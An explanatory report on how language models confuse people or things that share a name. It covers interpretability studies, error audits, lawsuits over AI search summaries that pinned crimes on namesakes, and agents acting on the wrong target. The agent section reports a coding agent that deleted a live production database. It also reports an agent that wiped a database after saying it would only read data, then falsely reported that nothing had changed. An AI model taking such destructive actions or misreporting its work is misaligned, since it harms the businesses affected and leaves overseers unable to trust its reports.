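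### Reading and changing internal states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each list then passes through a few dozen layers that update it. Components called attention heads carry information between tokens, so the numbers for "Jordan" can reflect the word "professor" earlier in the sentence. The list for one token at one layer is called an internal state.

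Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these states, such as whether a name belongs to a real person. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the model may still not use it. To test whether it does, researchers change the states and check whether the answer changes. They can add a fixed pattern of numbers (steering) or copy a state from one run of the model into another (patching). To find patterns to test, many use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Some features correspond to something recognisable, such as an unfamiliar name.

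### Does the model represent two entities?

Sakata and colleagues ran about 160,000 labelled sentences through five models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3 8B, and recorded the model's state at the last token of each mention. For each entity, they formed a cluster around the average of its states. They then measured purity, the share of states in the cluster that belong to the entity, and inverse purity, the share of the entity's states that fall inside the cluster. A combined score of 1 means the entity is completely separate from all others.

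At the input of Llama-2 7B, the internal representations of the country of Georgia and the US state of Georgia were mixed together, but by layer 8 of 32 they were clearly separate. Across all ambiguous names, the model's score rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 at layer 8. The best layers of the five models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 on ambiguous names, and between 0.66 and 0.8 on entities with several names. Separation peaked about a fifth of the way through the models.

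These were favourable conditions. Every entity had at least five mentions in the data, and the researchers reduced each state to the 20 dimensions that best separated the labelled entities. They also gave the model each sentence twice and used the state at the second occurrence of the name. A model processes text from left to right, so its state at the first occurrence can't reflect the words after it.

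Better separation was only weakly associated with better answers. Sakata and colleagues asked Llama-2 13B whether "X" referred to one of two entities, such as San Diego or San Francisco, after replacing the model's internal state for "X" with its state for a real mention of one of them. With states from early layers, the model chose correctly about 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The correlation between an entity's separation and the model's accuracy on it was about 0.18, so separation explains only about 3 percent of the variation in accuracy.

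#### When a common fact displaces a rare one

Even when a model represents two entities separately, one can interfere with the other. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "knowledge overshadowing" for cases in which a common pattern from training suppresses a rarer one. A model can then combine true facts into a false statement even if its training text contained no errors. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answered "Kim Jong Un" when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The strong link between the country and its leader outweighed the word "singer".

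Their measure of overshadowing compares two rates:

R = (how often the rare question gets the common answer) / (how often the common question gets the common answer)

If a model gives the common answer to 90 percent of common questions and 45 percent of rare ones, R is 0.5. To see what drives R, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial sequences of tokens in which the common pattern occurred between 2 and 100 times as often as the rare one. With P as that ratio, the results followed the formula

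R(P) = α log(P / P₀)

where α and P₀ are constants. Each doubling of P therefore adds the same amount to R. They found the same relationship for model size and for relative length, which is the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes the rare case. If two software manuals share 49 tokens of a passage and differ in a one-token version number, the relative length is 50. The formula would predict more confusion there than in a passage with a longer distinguishing description, although the experiments concerned facts from training and not retrieved passages.

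The effect of popularity is better supported than the effect of model size. Zhang and colleagues also found that frequent facts displaced rare ones in OLMo, an open model whose training text is public, and the law held in models they trained further on ordinary language. Later work such as *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (2025) has adopted their definition. But the finding that larger models overshadow more comes partly from models of up to 13 billion parameters trained on fewer than 20 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the usual amount. It also fits poorly with entity linking tests by Polat and colleagues, in which the much newer GPT-5.4-mini did almost as well on lesser-known namesakes as on famous ones.

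### How a familiar name can switch off a refusal

Even if a model can separate namesakes, it may have no internal mechanism that uses the difference. The best-studied candidate is a signal for whether a name is familiar.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity*, asked small open models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, they found one feature that was active mostly on known entities and another mostly on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated the first, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the second. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline to answer almost every question. Strengthening the known-entity feature made it give a date of birth for Wilson Brown,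 a made-up player it had previously declined to answer about.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs, diagrams that estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. The graphs suggest the following steps when a user asks which sport somebody plays:

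1. Features that lead to a "can't answer" response are active by default in any conversation between a user and the assistant.
2. An unfamiliar name such as Michael Batkin activates "unknown name" features, which strengthen the default, and the model apologises that it has no record of him.
3. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates features specific to him, which activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features.
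4. These suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features.
5. With the refusal suppressed, the features for Jordan and for sport produce the answer "Basketball".

When the researchers strengthened the "known" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. The same thing can happen without intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Several "known" features were weakly active because his name was familiar, even though the model couldn't correctly name one of his papers. Suppressing those features eventually made it decline to answer.

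This mechanism would guard poorly against referent confusion. A question about a baker called Michael Jordan contains the basketball player's familiar name, so it could switch off the refusal even if the model has no facts about the baker. This is an inference, because neither study gave the model retrieved text. They don't show whether a document about the basketball player would strengthen the effect, or whether a document about the baker would make the model treat an unfamiliar person as known.

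### Does the model rely on this signal?

Both studies changed the features far more than ordinary questions do, as Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge for theirs. A change that large might affect the answer through routes that the model doesn't normally use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature*, tested this with the features that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2 2B. Strong steering raised the model's refusal rate on questions about unknown entities from 33 to 79 percent. Setting the unknown-entity feature near the top of its natural range raised the rate by 1.5 percentage points, within the margin of error.

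In matched questions about known and unknown entities, the model declined the unknown ones 27.7 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-entity feature's natural value into the questions about known entities reproduced only 12 percent of that gap, again within the margin of error.

In another of their tests, the model was 11.2 points more accurate when a question used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", instead of a rare alias, such as "BFP4F". Patching the whole internal state from the common name into the question with the alias recovered nearly all of this gain, while copying only the known-entity feature recovered none. The state at the name therefore affects the answer, but this feature accounts for little of the effect, so the missing information might be elsewhere in that state. The same method could test namesakes directly by patching the state for the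 baker into a question about the basketball player and checking whether the answer changes.

Other work also finds familiarity signals that a model's behaviour doesn't follow. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) used states from layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B onwards to perfectly separate questions about real entities from questions about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". Yet adding the pattern that separated them made the model refuse less often. A different pattern, built from the opening words of cautious and confident answers, cut invented answers from about 70 to 40 percent. Many of the invented names sound made up, though, which isn't true of a namesake's name.

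In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tested twelve models on real and invented Polish people and places. Familiarity signals separated the real entities from the invented ones in every family of models, but only Gemma-4-12B regularly declined to answer. Qwen3-14B answered confidently even though it was right only 16 percent of the time on the most popular tenth of the real entities. A model can therefore have the signal without regularly declining to answer. In Gemma-4-12B, strong steering along the signal could raise refusals about well-known entities from 24 to 100 percent, or cut refusals about unknown ones from 73 percent to zero, but it is less clear whether the signal affects refusals without steering.

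Some models may also make a correct distinction but lose it before answering. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested whether models could match a person's name across writing systems. For Marathi cases that the models got wrong, a probe recovered the right judgement 78.9 percent of the time from the state at the question mark, but only 57.0 percent from the final position before the answer. This pattern isn't general, because in Hindi the probe did better at the final position in most layers. The results are also correlational, since a probe can find information that the model doesn't use.

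The model may also have no later check to catch a wrong choice. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes an experiment in which Gemma 2 2B looked up an answer in one prompt, and the resulting internal state was patched into its processing of another. The model gave that answer even when the entity was absent from the current prompt. The paper concludes that the model has no mechanism to suppress such answers. The result comes from a small model in an artificial situation, but it suggests that once the model has picked up a namesake's fact, it does not check that fact against the question again.

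### Has training made the model rely on the context?

The forum post *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* offers the intuition that models are trained to prefer any answer over none. It also suggests that their training text contains few examples of people admitting ignorance.

*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It compares base models, which have learned only to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions, which were trained further to act as assistants. Each question came with a relevant document, a distracting one that resembled the question but didn't support the answer, or a random one. The table shows the percentage of trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B answered wrongly or declined to answer; it answered the rest correctly.

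| Could the model answer without documents? | Document | Base: wrong | Base: declined | Tuned: wrong | Tuned: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Relevant | 4.2 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Yes | Distracting | 15.8 | 4.7 | 29.7 | 61.8 |
| Yes | Random | 6.8 | 3.8 | 0.7 | 97.6 |
| No | Relevant | 35.6 | 11.9 | 27.8 | 7.0 |
| No | Distracting | 72.4 | 12.8 | 25.1 | 74.2 |
| No | Random | 65.4 | 19.0 | 1.9 | 98.1 |

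The training seems to have made the model depend on the document. On questions that the model could answer by itself, the base version answered 79.5 percent correctly when given a distracting document, while the tuned version answered only 8.5 percent correctly and was wrong almost twice as often. The tuned version also declined to answer far more often than the base version, so the training did not teach it to prefer any answer over none. The dependence varies between models, and the tuned versions of Llama 4 and Qwen3-Next still answered 35 and 49 percent of such questions correctly with distracting documents.

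Yeh and Li also examined the state at the last token of the prompt, which the model uses directly to produce the first word of the answer. Random documents shifted this state the most, and larger shifts were associated with more refusals. In Llama 4, prompts with random documents formed a separate group by layer 23. Prompts with relevant and distracting documents remained mixed until about layer 35 and were not fully separable even at the final layer. A page about a namesake probably resembles a distracting document more than a random one, so the model may detect the mismatch late or not at all. This evidence is correlational too, since Yeh and Li did not alter the states to test whether the answers changed.

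The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes methods that edit a model's features to make it rely more on the supplied text or more on what it learned in training. Neither setting is right for every namesake, because a model can rely on its training only for people it has learned about.

#### How wrong answers form

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied attribution graphs to answers that drew on retrieved documents. These graphs estimate how much each token contributes to others on the way to the answer. They compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers by Llama 3 8B on each of three sets of questions that require several facts. The graphs of correct answers had longer chains of influence, more connections between tokens, and more activity in the middle layers, while a few tokens dominated the graphs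 of incorrect answers.

Guo and colleagues then tested the model on 667 questions with a mixture of supporting and distracting passages. When the model answered correctly, the tokens of the question influenced one another more strongly, especially in the early layers. When it was wrong, more of the influence ran directly from the question to answer words that matched the retrieved text. They interpret this as the model relying on text that resembles the question before it has fully processed the question. But difficult questions could cause both the wrong answers and the different patterns of influence, so the comparison alone doesn't establish why the model answered wrongly.

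Their intervention is stronger evidence. In the early layers, they increased attention among the question's tokens by 50 percent and halved attention to the documents. In later layers, they increased the attention linking the question to the emerging answer by 50 percent. Accuracy rose from 56.5 to 61.6 percent, or about 34 more correct answers. They made all three changes together, so it is unclear which helped. They also tested the changes on the same questions in which they found the pattern. More attention to the question can help with namesakes only if the question contains a distinguishing detail, such as Abe Lincoln's instrument.

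## How often does this happen in real products, and what harm has followed?

Nobody has published a rate of referent confusion for a public product, such as the AI summaries in Google's search results. The closest audit covered an experimental system and found that a related kind of error accounted for about a third of wrong answers. Lawsuits over public products show how referent confusion happens and the harm it can cause, including a cancelled concert and false reports of criminal convictions.

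### What error audits count

*A-RAG* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that searches a collection of documents repeatedly before it answers. The agent can search by keyword or by meaning, then open promising chunks. The researchers tested it with GPT-5-mini on MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two sets of questions whose answers each require several facts. They examined the first 100 wrong answers from each set by hand.

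Errors in the model's chain of reasoning made up 82 of 100 wrong answers on MuSiQue and 45 of 100 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Entity confusion reportedly caused 40 percent of these reasoning errors on MuSiQue and 71 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA, or about a third of all wrong answers on each.

| Reason for the wrong answer | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Entity confusion | 33 | 32 |
| Other errors in the chain of reasoning | 49 | 13 |
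| The model gave up | 3 | 33 |
| The collection lacked the answer | 6 | 3 |
| The grader marked a correct answer wrong | 9 | 19 |

The agent correctly answered 74.1 percent of the questions on MuSiQue and 89.7 percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA. If the first 100 wrong answers were typical, entity confusion caused errors in 8 or 9 of every 100 answers on MuSiQue and about 3 of every 100 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

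The true rate of referent confusion in this system could be higher or lower than these figures. Du and colleagues count an error as entity confusion if the model read a chunk with the answer but "is distracted by other information". This definition could include taking the wrong date from a page about the right person, which isn't referent confusion. But it leaves out every case in which the search returned only documents about something else, because the model never read a chunk with the answer.

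The audit suggests that the problem remains when search improves. In a simpler system that used an older model, GPT-4o-mini, and searched only once per question, failed searches and missing documents caused 51 of 100 wrong answers on MuSiQue. Du and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty has shifted from finding documents to reasoning about them. However, they changed both the model and the search method, so the comparison doesn't show which change was responsible.

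Other audits don't count the error. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) analysed agents that browse the web to find a fact or write a long report, using about 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. It lists 18 types of error, from malformed tool calls to drifting from the user's goal, but using a document about the wrong entity is not one of them.

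Such errors would be counted under other headings, if at all. An agent that accepts the first person with the right name might be classed as having stopped too early, which was the diagnosis for 75 of GPT-5-mini's 100 attempts on one benchmark. The three error types for long reports are ignoring contradictions between sources, making unsupported claims, and drifting off the goal. A passage that accurately summarises a page about a namesake need not involve any of these, so it might not be counted as an error.

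Only general assurances of accuracy are available for public products. *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) reports that Google told Reuters the overwhelming majority of its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, are accurate. Even if that is true, many people could still be falsely described. For example, a hypothetical service that wrote 100 million summaries a day and described the wrong person in one of every 100,000 would make 1,000 such errors daily, despite being 99.999 percent accurate on this point.

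### Another man's criminal record

*Battle v. Microsoft*, filed in US federal court in Maryland in 2023, is one of the earliest lawsuits over a merged identity. Jeffery Battle is an aerospace educator whose business is called The Aerospace Professor. According to his complaint, searches for his name on Microsoft's Bing produced an AI summary that described his work and then attributed to him an 18-year prison sentence for seditious conspiracy. The man who received that sentence was Jeffrey Leon Battle, whose first name differs by the order of two letters.

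The first half of this summary was true of the educator, and the second half was true of someone else. A reader who recognised the educator's business in the first half would have reason to believe the second. In October 2024, the court sent the dispute to arbitration, a private alternative to a trial, so it never ruled on whether Microsoft was responsible for the summary.

The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost work because of a similar error. In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled his concert after a Google AI Overview described him as a convicted sex offender, based on another man's convictions. MacIsaac sued Google for $1.5 million but discontinued the suit on July 29, 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

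Accounts differ on whether the other man had the same full name as MacIsaac or only the same surname. If they shared only a surname, comparing the full name in the source with the one in the search would have revealed the mistake. If they shared both names, Google's system would have needed another detail, such as age, occupation or home town, to tell them apart.

### Two publishers and somebody else's scam

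The best-documented case comes from Germany, where a court examined the summaries, their sources and Google's defence in detail. On May 28, 2026, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making several damaging claims about two publishers. One runs the online shop Verlagshaus24, which sells the publications of 12 imprints. The other, its subsidiary, publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the name GeraMond.

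When somebody typed "Verlagshaus24" into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche" ("scam"). The official German text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), reproduces two AI Overviews that the publishers found with this search in January 2026.

The summary of January 20 began with "Yes" and said Verlagshaus24 was known for dubious business practices. It connected the shop with "subscription traps" and with two other businesses, Medienverlag24 and SEO Dienstleistungs-GmbH, and claimed that the firm often changed its name to make itself harder to identify. It advised customers not to pay unjustified bills and to consult a lawyer. The summary of January 26 said Verlagshaus24 was "also known as Medienverlag24" and described unexpected bills for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many recipients could not remember.

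Both summaries cited a law firm's article warning about such practices. The article doesn't mention either publisher, and none of the other linked pages connected the publishers with those businesses.

The two names probably contributed to the error. "Verlagshaus24" means roughly "publishing house 24" and "Medienverlag24" means "media publisher 24", so a retriever that ranks texts by meaning would score them as very similar. The word "scam" in the query also raised the ranking of pages about scams, whoever had run them. The judgment doesn't cover how the search worked, so this explanation is an inference from the names and the query.

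#### Complaint and correction

The publishers' lawyers emailed Google on February 2. Google replied the same day, saying it could not process complaints sent to that address and referring them to an online form, which they then used. A search on February 10 still produced a similar summary. On February 24, Google asked for more information.

Some later summaries instead warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious business that other pages mentioned in a similar context. Google's system could therefore produce text that kept the two apart. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning and argued that an injunction was no longer needed.

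The court disagreed. It noted that the summaries varied and that Google couldn't rule out that the old claims would return. Google had also declined to give a formal undertaking, backed by a penalty, not to repeat them.

#### Why the court treated the summary as Google's own statement

German law treats a search engine that lists other people's pages more leniently than a publisher. The search engine has to act only when somebody notifies it of an obvious violation. The courts adopted this rule because a search engine can't check every page it lists, and the internet would be unusable without search engines. Google argued that the rule also covered its summaries, since they merely displayed information from other sites.

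The judges gave several reasons for rejecting this argument:

- The summaries answered the question in their own words and added advice and a structure that the sources didn't have.
- Above all, they contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, including the connection between the publishers and the other businesses.
- Google can compare a summary with its sources without contacting the people who wrote them.
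- People can use the internet without AI summaries, because ordinary links already help them find what they need.

Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the summaries were understandable without the links and gave no sign that they might be unreliable. It compared their readers to people who see only a newspaper's front page, where the publisher is responsible for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every source themselves.

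The judges also considered a narrower rule, under which Google would have to check a summary only after a complaint. Google would have lost under that rule too, because the publishers had complained twice and the court found that Google still hadn't compared the summary with its sources.

#### Which claims the ruling covers

Only some of the claims in the summaries came from other companies. Google submitted customer reviews of Verlagshaus24 with complaints about paid subscriptions that were not received, unjustified reminders and poor service. The court still forbade claims that the publishers kept demanding money after payment, failed to unlock digital content and ignored enquiries. German law requires whoever makes statements this damaging to prove them, and the court didn't accept anonymous reviews as proof.

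So the ruling covers both misattributed facts and unproven complaints about the right company. Its strongest evidence of referent confusion concerns the alleged link with the other businesses and the "Premium Gold" bills. The publishers submitted an affidavit saying they had no connection with those businesses, and Google offered no substantial evidence against it.

The publishers lost on two points. They had not disproved a claim that they worked with a particular debt collection agency, and the court didn't consider that claim damaging enough to require Google to prove it. They also wanted to ban the statement that they sold subscriptions and collected payments in a dubious manner. The court found no such statement in the summaries, although the last line of the first summary described "a known scam" in nearly those words.

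Google has to pay 80 percent of the legal costs and risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. On June 12, it announced that it would appeal, and said the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way AI Overviews work. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* points out that Google did not explain how it distinguishes such errors from the rest of its summaries. The ruling is not final, as Connor reported for Deutsche Welle, and the appeal appears to be undecided. *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the ruling is only a preliminary injunction and does not bind other courts.

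### A professor and another professor's conviction

A second German court has since ruled against Google in a similar case, this time about a person. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* ("Google is liable for AI Mode"; Pfitzer, 2026) describes an interim injunction from the regional court in Aachen concerning AI Mode, a part of Google's search that writes longer answers.

The plaintiff is a doctor who was a senior physician and professor at a university hospital until the end of June 2026. On August 28, a colleague told him about Google's answer to a search for his name together with "Freistellung", the German word for releasing an employee from duties. According to Google's answer, he had been released from his duties, convicted of a crime and involved in several employment lawsuits. All of these events concerned another former university professor.

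The doctor wrote to Google on the same day, explained the mistake and asked it to delete the text. Google replied that it would take no action. A formal warning from his lawyer on September 15 also had no effect, and another search with additional terms produced similar claims. He then asked the court for an urgent order. *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* ("Google is liable for false statements by AI"; Schebitz, 2026) reported in early October that the court had granted it.

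Like the publishers, the doctor had complained before he sued. In both cases, the search combined the plaintiff's name with a damaging word. No correct document existed for either search, and both systems supplied an event involving another person or business instead of reporting that they had found nothing.

### Who is responsible for a merged identity?

When an AI system merges two identities, the false statement often has no human author. In the Munich case, the claim that the publishers were involved in the scheme first appeared in Google's summary. The law firm that wrote the cited article had said nothing about the publishers, so they had no reason to sue the firm. The judges feared that people in this position might have no effective remedy if Google had to remove only obvious violations.

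This makes merged identities an unusually strong case for holding the provider responsible. Another German ruling from the same week provides a contrast because it involved no mistaken identity. A perfume company objected to AI summaries that named cheaper "scent twins" of its products and linked to the sellers. On June 1, 2026, a regional court in Berlin rejected the company's trademark claims because users would understand the text as a summary of other sites, and each statement had a link to a matching search result.

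Lawyers disagree about how far apart the two courts are. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes "markedly different views" and calls the Berlin approach more realistic, because treating every AI answer as the provider's own statement could lead companies to remove too much. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) argues that the rulings are compatible, because the Berlin summaries stayed close to the search results while the Munich ones went well beyond them.

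On that reading, a merged identity belongs with the Munich case, because even if every source is accurate, none supports the claim that two people or companies are one. The Berlin ruling also concerned trademark law, where the issue is whether Google used a brand in its own advertising. Defamation law applies a different test, so the Berlin court could reject the trademark claim without protecting a false accusation.

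Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, places the Munich ruling in a wider trend. Courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have also accepted that companies can be responsible for what their AI systems produce, based on competition law or personal rights. The Hamm case can go to Germany's highest civil court, whose decision could carry more weight than any of these rulings. But Vetrugno's conclusion that German courts are converging seems premature given the Berlin ruling.

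A person might also have legal options that a company lacks. The EU's data protection regulation lets individuals ask a company to erase personal data about them in certain circumstances. The Munich court didn't apply the regulation because it protects only natural persons, so the publishers had to rely on the German law of personality rights, which also protects a company's reputation.

No US court decided the question in Battle's case. Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* argues that US law might reach a similar result if a company knows that its software regularly produces a particular false statement and fails to take prompt and reasonable steps. The company could then be liable even under the demanding standard of knowing or reckless falsehood. A temporary injunction like the one in Munich would be harder to get in the US.

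#### What a provider would have to check

Grünecker notes that, for search companies, the duty to investigate complaints may matter more in practice than whose statement a summary is. The Munich court suggested comparing the summary with its sources, which would have been enough in that case because the cited article never mentioned the publishers.

When two people share a name, a claim can match the source's wording but be about the wrong person, as with Andrew Jackson on the Wisconsin alumni page. The reviewer then has to work out whom the source describes, perhaps from an age, a workplace or a photograph. An outsider may not be able to tell from the page alone, so the provider might have to ask the person who complained for evidence or remove the claim until this is settled.

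A company that quickly removed information after every complaint would also hide accurate information, because people convicted of a crime could falsely claim that a namesake committed it. The publishers' case was easier than most because Google could discover from its own sources that there was no connection.

### Who is most exposed?

The known cases show that public products merge identities, and that people can lose work or have their reputations damaged as a result. We can't estimate from them how often this happens, because they come only from people who discovered the error and had the evidence and means to pursue it. They also overrepresent accusations of crime and fraud. Someone whose birthday or degree is confused with a namesake's has little reason to sue, so these mistakes could be far more common without appearing in court records.

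Whether people find out about a false summary of themselves depends partly on luck. The doctor learned of his supposed conviction from a colleague, and MacIsaac learned of his when he lost a concert. An employer who rejects an applicant after reading a false summary may never mention the reason. A single search can't rule out the problem either, because the answers change. The publishers received two substantially different summaries within a week, and later ones included a warning against the confusion in the earlier ones.

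People who share a name with someone notorious are at particular risk if little has been written about them, because searches tend to return results about the better-known namesake. Small companies with descriptive names face a related problem, since several businesses in one industry may build their names from the same ordinary words. The confusion can also affect well-known people, such as the musician MacIsaac, about whom much accurate information was available.

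The harm is likely to be greatest for people whose work depends on strangers looking them up, such as doctors, teachers and performers. These strangers often search for a name with a word like "scam" or "conviction", the kind of search that caused trouble in Germany.

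## What goes wrong when an agent acts on the wrong target?

An agent that confuses two things can take a wrong-target action, doing the right kind of thing to the wrong entity, such as emailing the wrong person or deleting the wrong database. This can do harm before anyone reads anything, whereas a false summary does harm when someone reads and believes it. In an experiment designed to isolate this error, five models never chose the wrong tool, but when they had to act, they chose the wrong target about a quarter of the time. A check that let them stop and ask prevented all of these errors, but it also stopped many actions that would have been correct.

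By late 2026, consumers could use agents that send email and make purchases through their accounts, so the problem no longer affects only programmers.

### What changes when text becomes action

When an assistant answers a question with facts about the wrong Alex, the user may notice the mistake on reading the answer, but an agent's tool call takes effect before the user finds out about it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

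Some actions can't be undone, such as sending a confidential contract to a competitor. In other cases, whether an action can be undone depends on how the agent acted. PocketOS kept its data with the hosting company Railway. Customers who deleted data on Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the agent sent its request through a programming interface, where deletion was immediate. Abdelwahab of Railway writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to the interface.

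An action on the wrong target can look normal in a log. The agent's request carried a valid access token, so Railway's system treated it like a request from a person or an automated script. The request identified its target only by a code beginning with 3d2c42fb. The code doesn't show whether the data belongs to a test system or a working business, so a reviewer would have to look up the code to discover the error.

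The agent's report may not reveal the damage. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes an agent that emptied the company's live database while trying to inspect it. Just before running the command, the agent wrote that it would only read data, and just afterwards it reported that the database was "completely healthy" and that it had changed nothing. Seventy-two seconds after the command, a returning user received a new account because the old one no longer existed. Wisp found the cause by searching nearly 2,000 saved agent sessions for destructive commands.

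### The right tool and the wrong entity

Tests of agents usually check whether the agent chose a suitable tool, filled in its fields correctly and finished the task. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) argue that an agent can do well on such tests and still act on the wrong thing. If a user says "email Alex about the launch", the agent may correctly choose the email tool but write to the wrong Alex.

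They therefore score the two choices separately. An entity binding failure, their term for a wrong-target action, occurs when

chosen tool = correct tool, and chosen entity ≠ intended entity

Many requests involve several entities. To carry out "Send Alex the latest launch document," an agent has to identify both the right person and the right document, and a mistake about either makes the action wrong. The chance of a mistake therefore grows with the number of entities. If an agent identified each entity correctly 90 percent of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would identify all the entities in a three-entity request only about 73 percent of the time.

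Suresh Babu and Indukuri also weight each error by the risk of the action. They rate opening the wrong document as low risk and drafting a reply in the wrong email thread as medium. Sending, sharing and updating are high risk, and deleting, cancelling and closing are critical.

#### The experiment

They wrote 60 tasks for a simulated office with email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue tickets. Each task included a request, a set of tools and a list of records. The five models were Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Nova Premier, Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

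Every model attempted every task under six methods, for 1,800 runs in total. In the direct method, the model received everything and had to make a tool call. Two other methods first removed tools that seemed irrelevant, one by comparing each tool's meaning with the request and the other by identifying which tool the task needed next. A fourth method gave the model a list of candidate entities. All four methods required the model to choose a target.

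The remaining two methods added a step between choosing a tool and using it, in which the model could ask the user a question instead of acting. One of them also required the model to record its evidence for each entity.

| Method | Completed correctly | Safe success | Wrong tool | Wrong entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 74.0% | 74.0% | 0% | 26.0% |
| Tools filtered by meaning | 75.0% | 75.7% | 0% | 24.0% |
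| Tools filtered by what the task needs next | 74.3% | 74.3% | 0% | 25.7% |
| List of candidate entities | 74.0% | 74.0% | 0% | 26.0% |
| Gate | 31.7% | 40.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gate with recorded evidence | 26.0% | 34.3% | 0% | 0% |

Safe success counts the tasks the model completed correctly, plus those where asking was the right response because the request didn't identify a single target.

Filtering the tools made little difference because the models already chose the right tool every time. The list of candidates didn't help either. It included both Alexes but didn't indicate which one the user meant, so the model still had to pick one.

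The next table shows how often the models acted on the wrong entity in each of the eight task conditions. The list of candidates and the direct method gave the same results, so they share a column.

| Condition | What makes the target hard to identify | Direct, or list of candidates | Tools filtered by meaning | Tools filtered by next need | Either gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Nothing: only one entity fits | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
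| Name collision | People or objects have the same or similar names | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Document version | Several versions or similar titles exist | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Temporal | The answer depends on a date or on which item is newest | 100% | 90% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Account collision | Several customer accounts or subsidiaries fit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Near duplicate | Records have almost the same description | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
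| Cross-system | A project's name appears in several systems | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| True ambiguity | The request fits several entities equally well | 100% | 92% | 100% | 0% |

The models always picked the right document version, account and near duplicate, even though retrievers often confuse such nearly identical items. In these cases, the request or the records contained enough information to identify the right item, and the model could compare the records side by side. This kind of comparison also helped language models in the entity linking tests by Haffoudhi and colleagues.

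### How the gate works

The gate turns the question "Which entity fits best?" into "Does one entity fit well enough to act on?" For each proposed tool call, it follows these steps:

1. List the entities that the tool requires. An email needs a recipient, while a thread and an attachment are optional.
2. For each mention in the request, collect every plausible candidate.
3. Give each candidate a score between 0 and 1 for how well it fits, and select the best.
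4. Record the evidence for that choice, such as an address, a job title or a recent message.
5. Check that the best score is above a minimum, τ.
6. Check that it exceeds the runner-up's score by more than a margin, δ.
7. Run the tool if every required entity passes both checks. Otherwise, ask the user a question that describes the remaining candidates.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the minimum score τ is 0.7 and the minimum difference δ is 0.2. For "email Alex about the launch", Alex Chen on the launch team scores 0.85 and Alex Kumar in customer support scores 0.75. Both scores exceed τ, but they differ by only 0.10, so the agent asks which Alex the user means. If the user had written "Alex on the launch team", the scores might have been 0.95 and 0.30, and the agent would have sent the email.

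The margin check catches near ties between namesakes, while the minimum score catches cases where nobody on the list fits. Without the minimum, a system would match the plumber called Abe Lincoln to the president. If the only Alex in the user's contacts works for an unrelated firm and scores 0.4, there is no runner-up to compare him with, so only the minimum stops the agent from emailing him.

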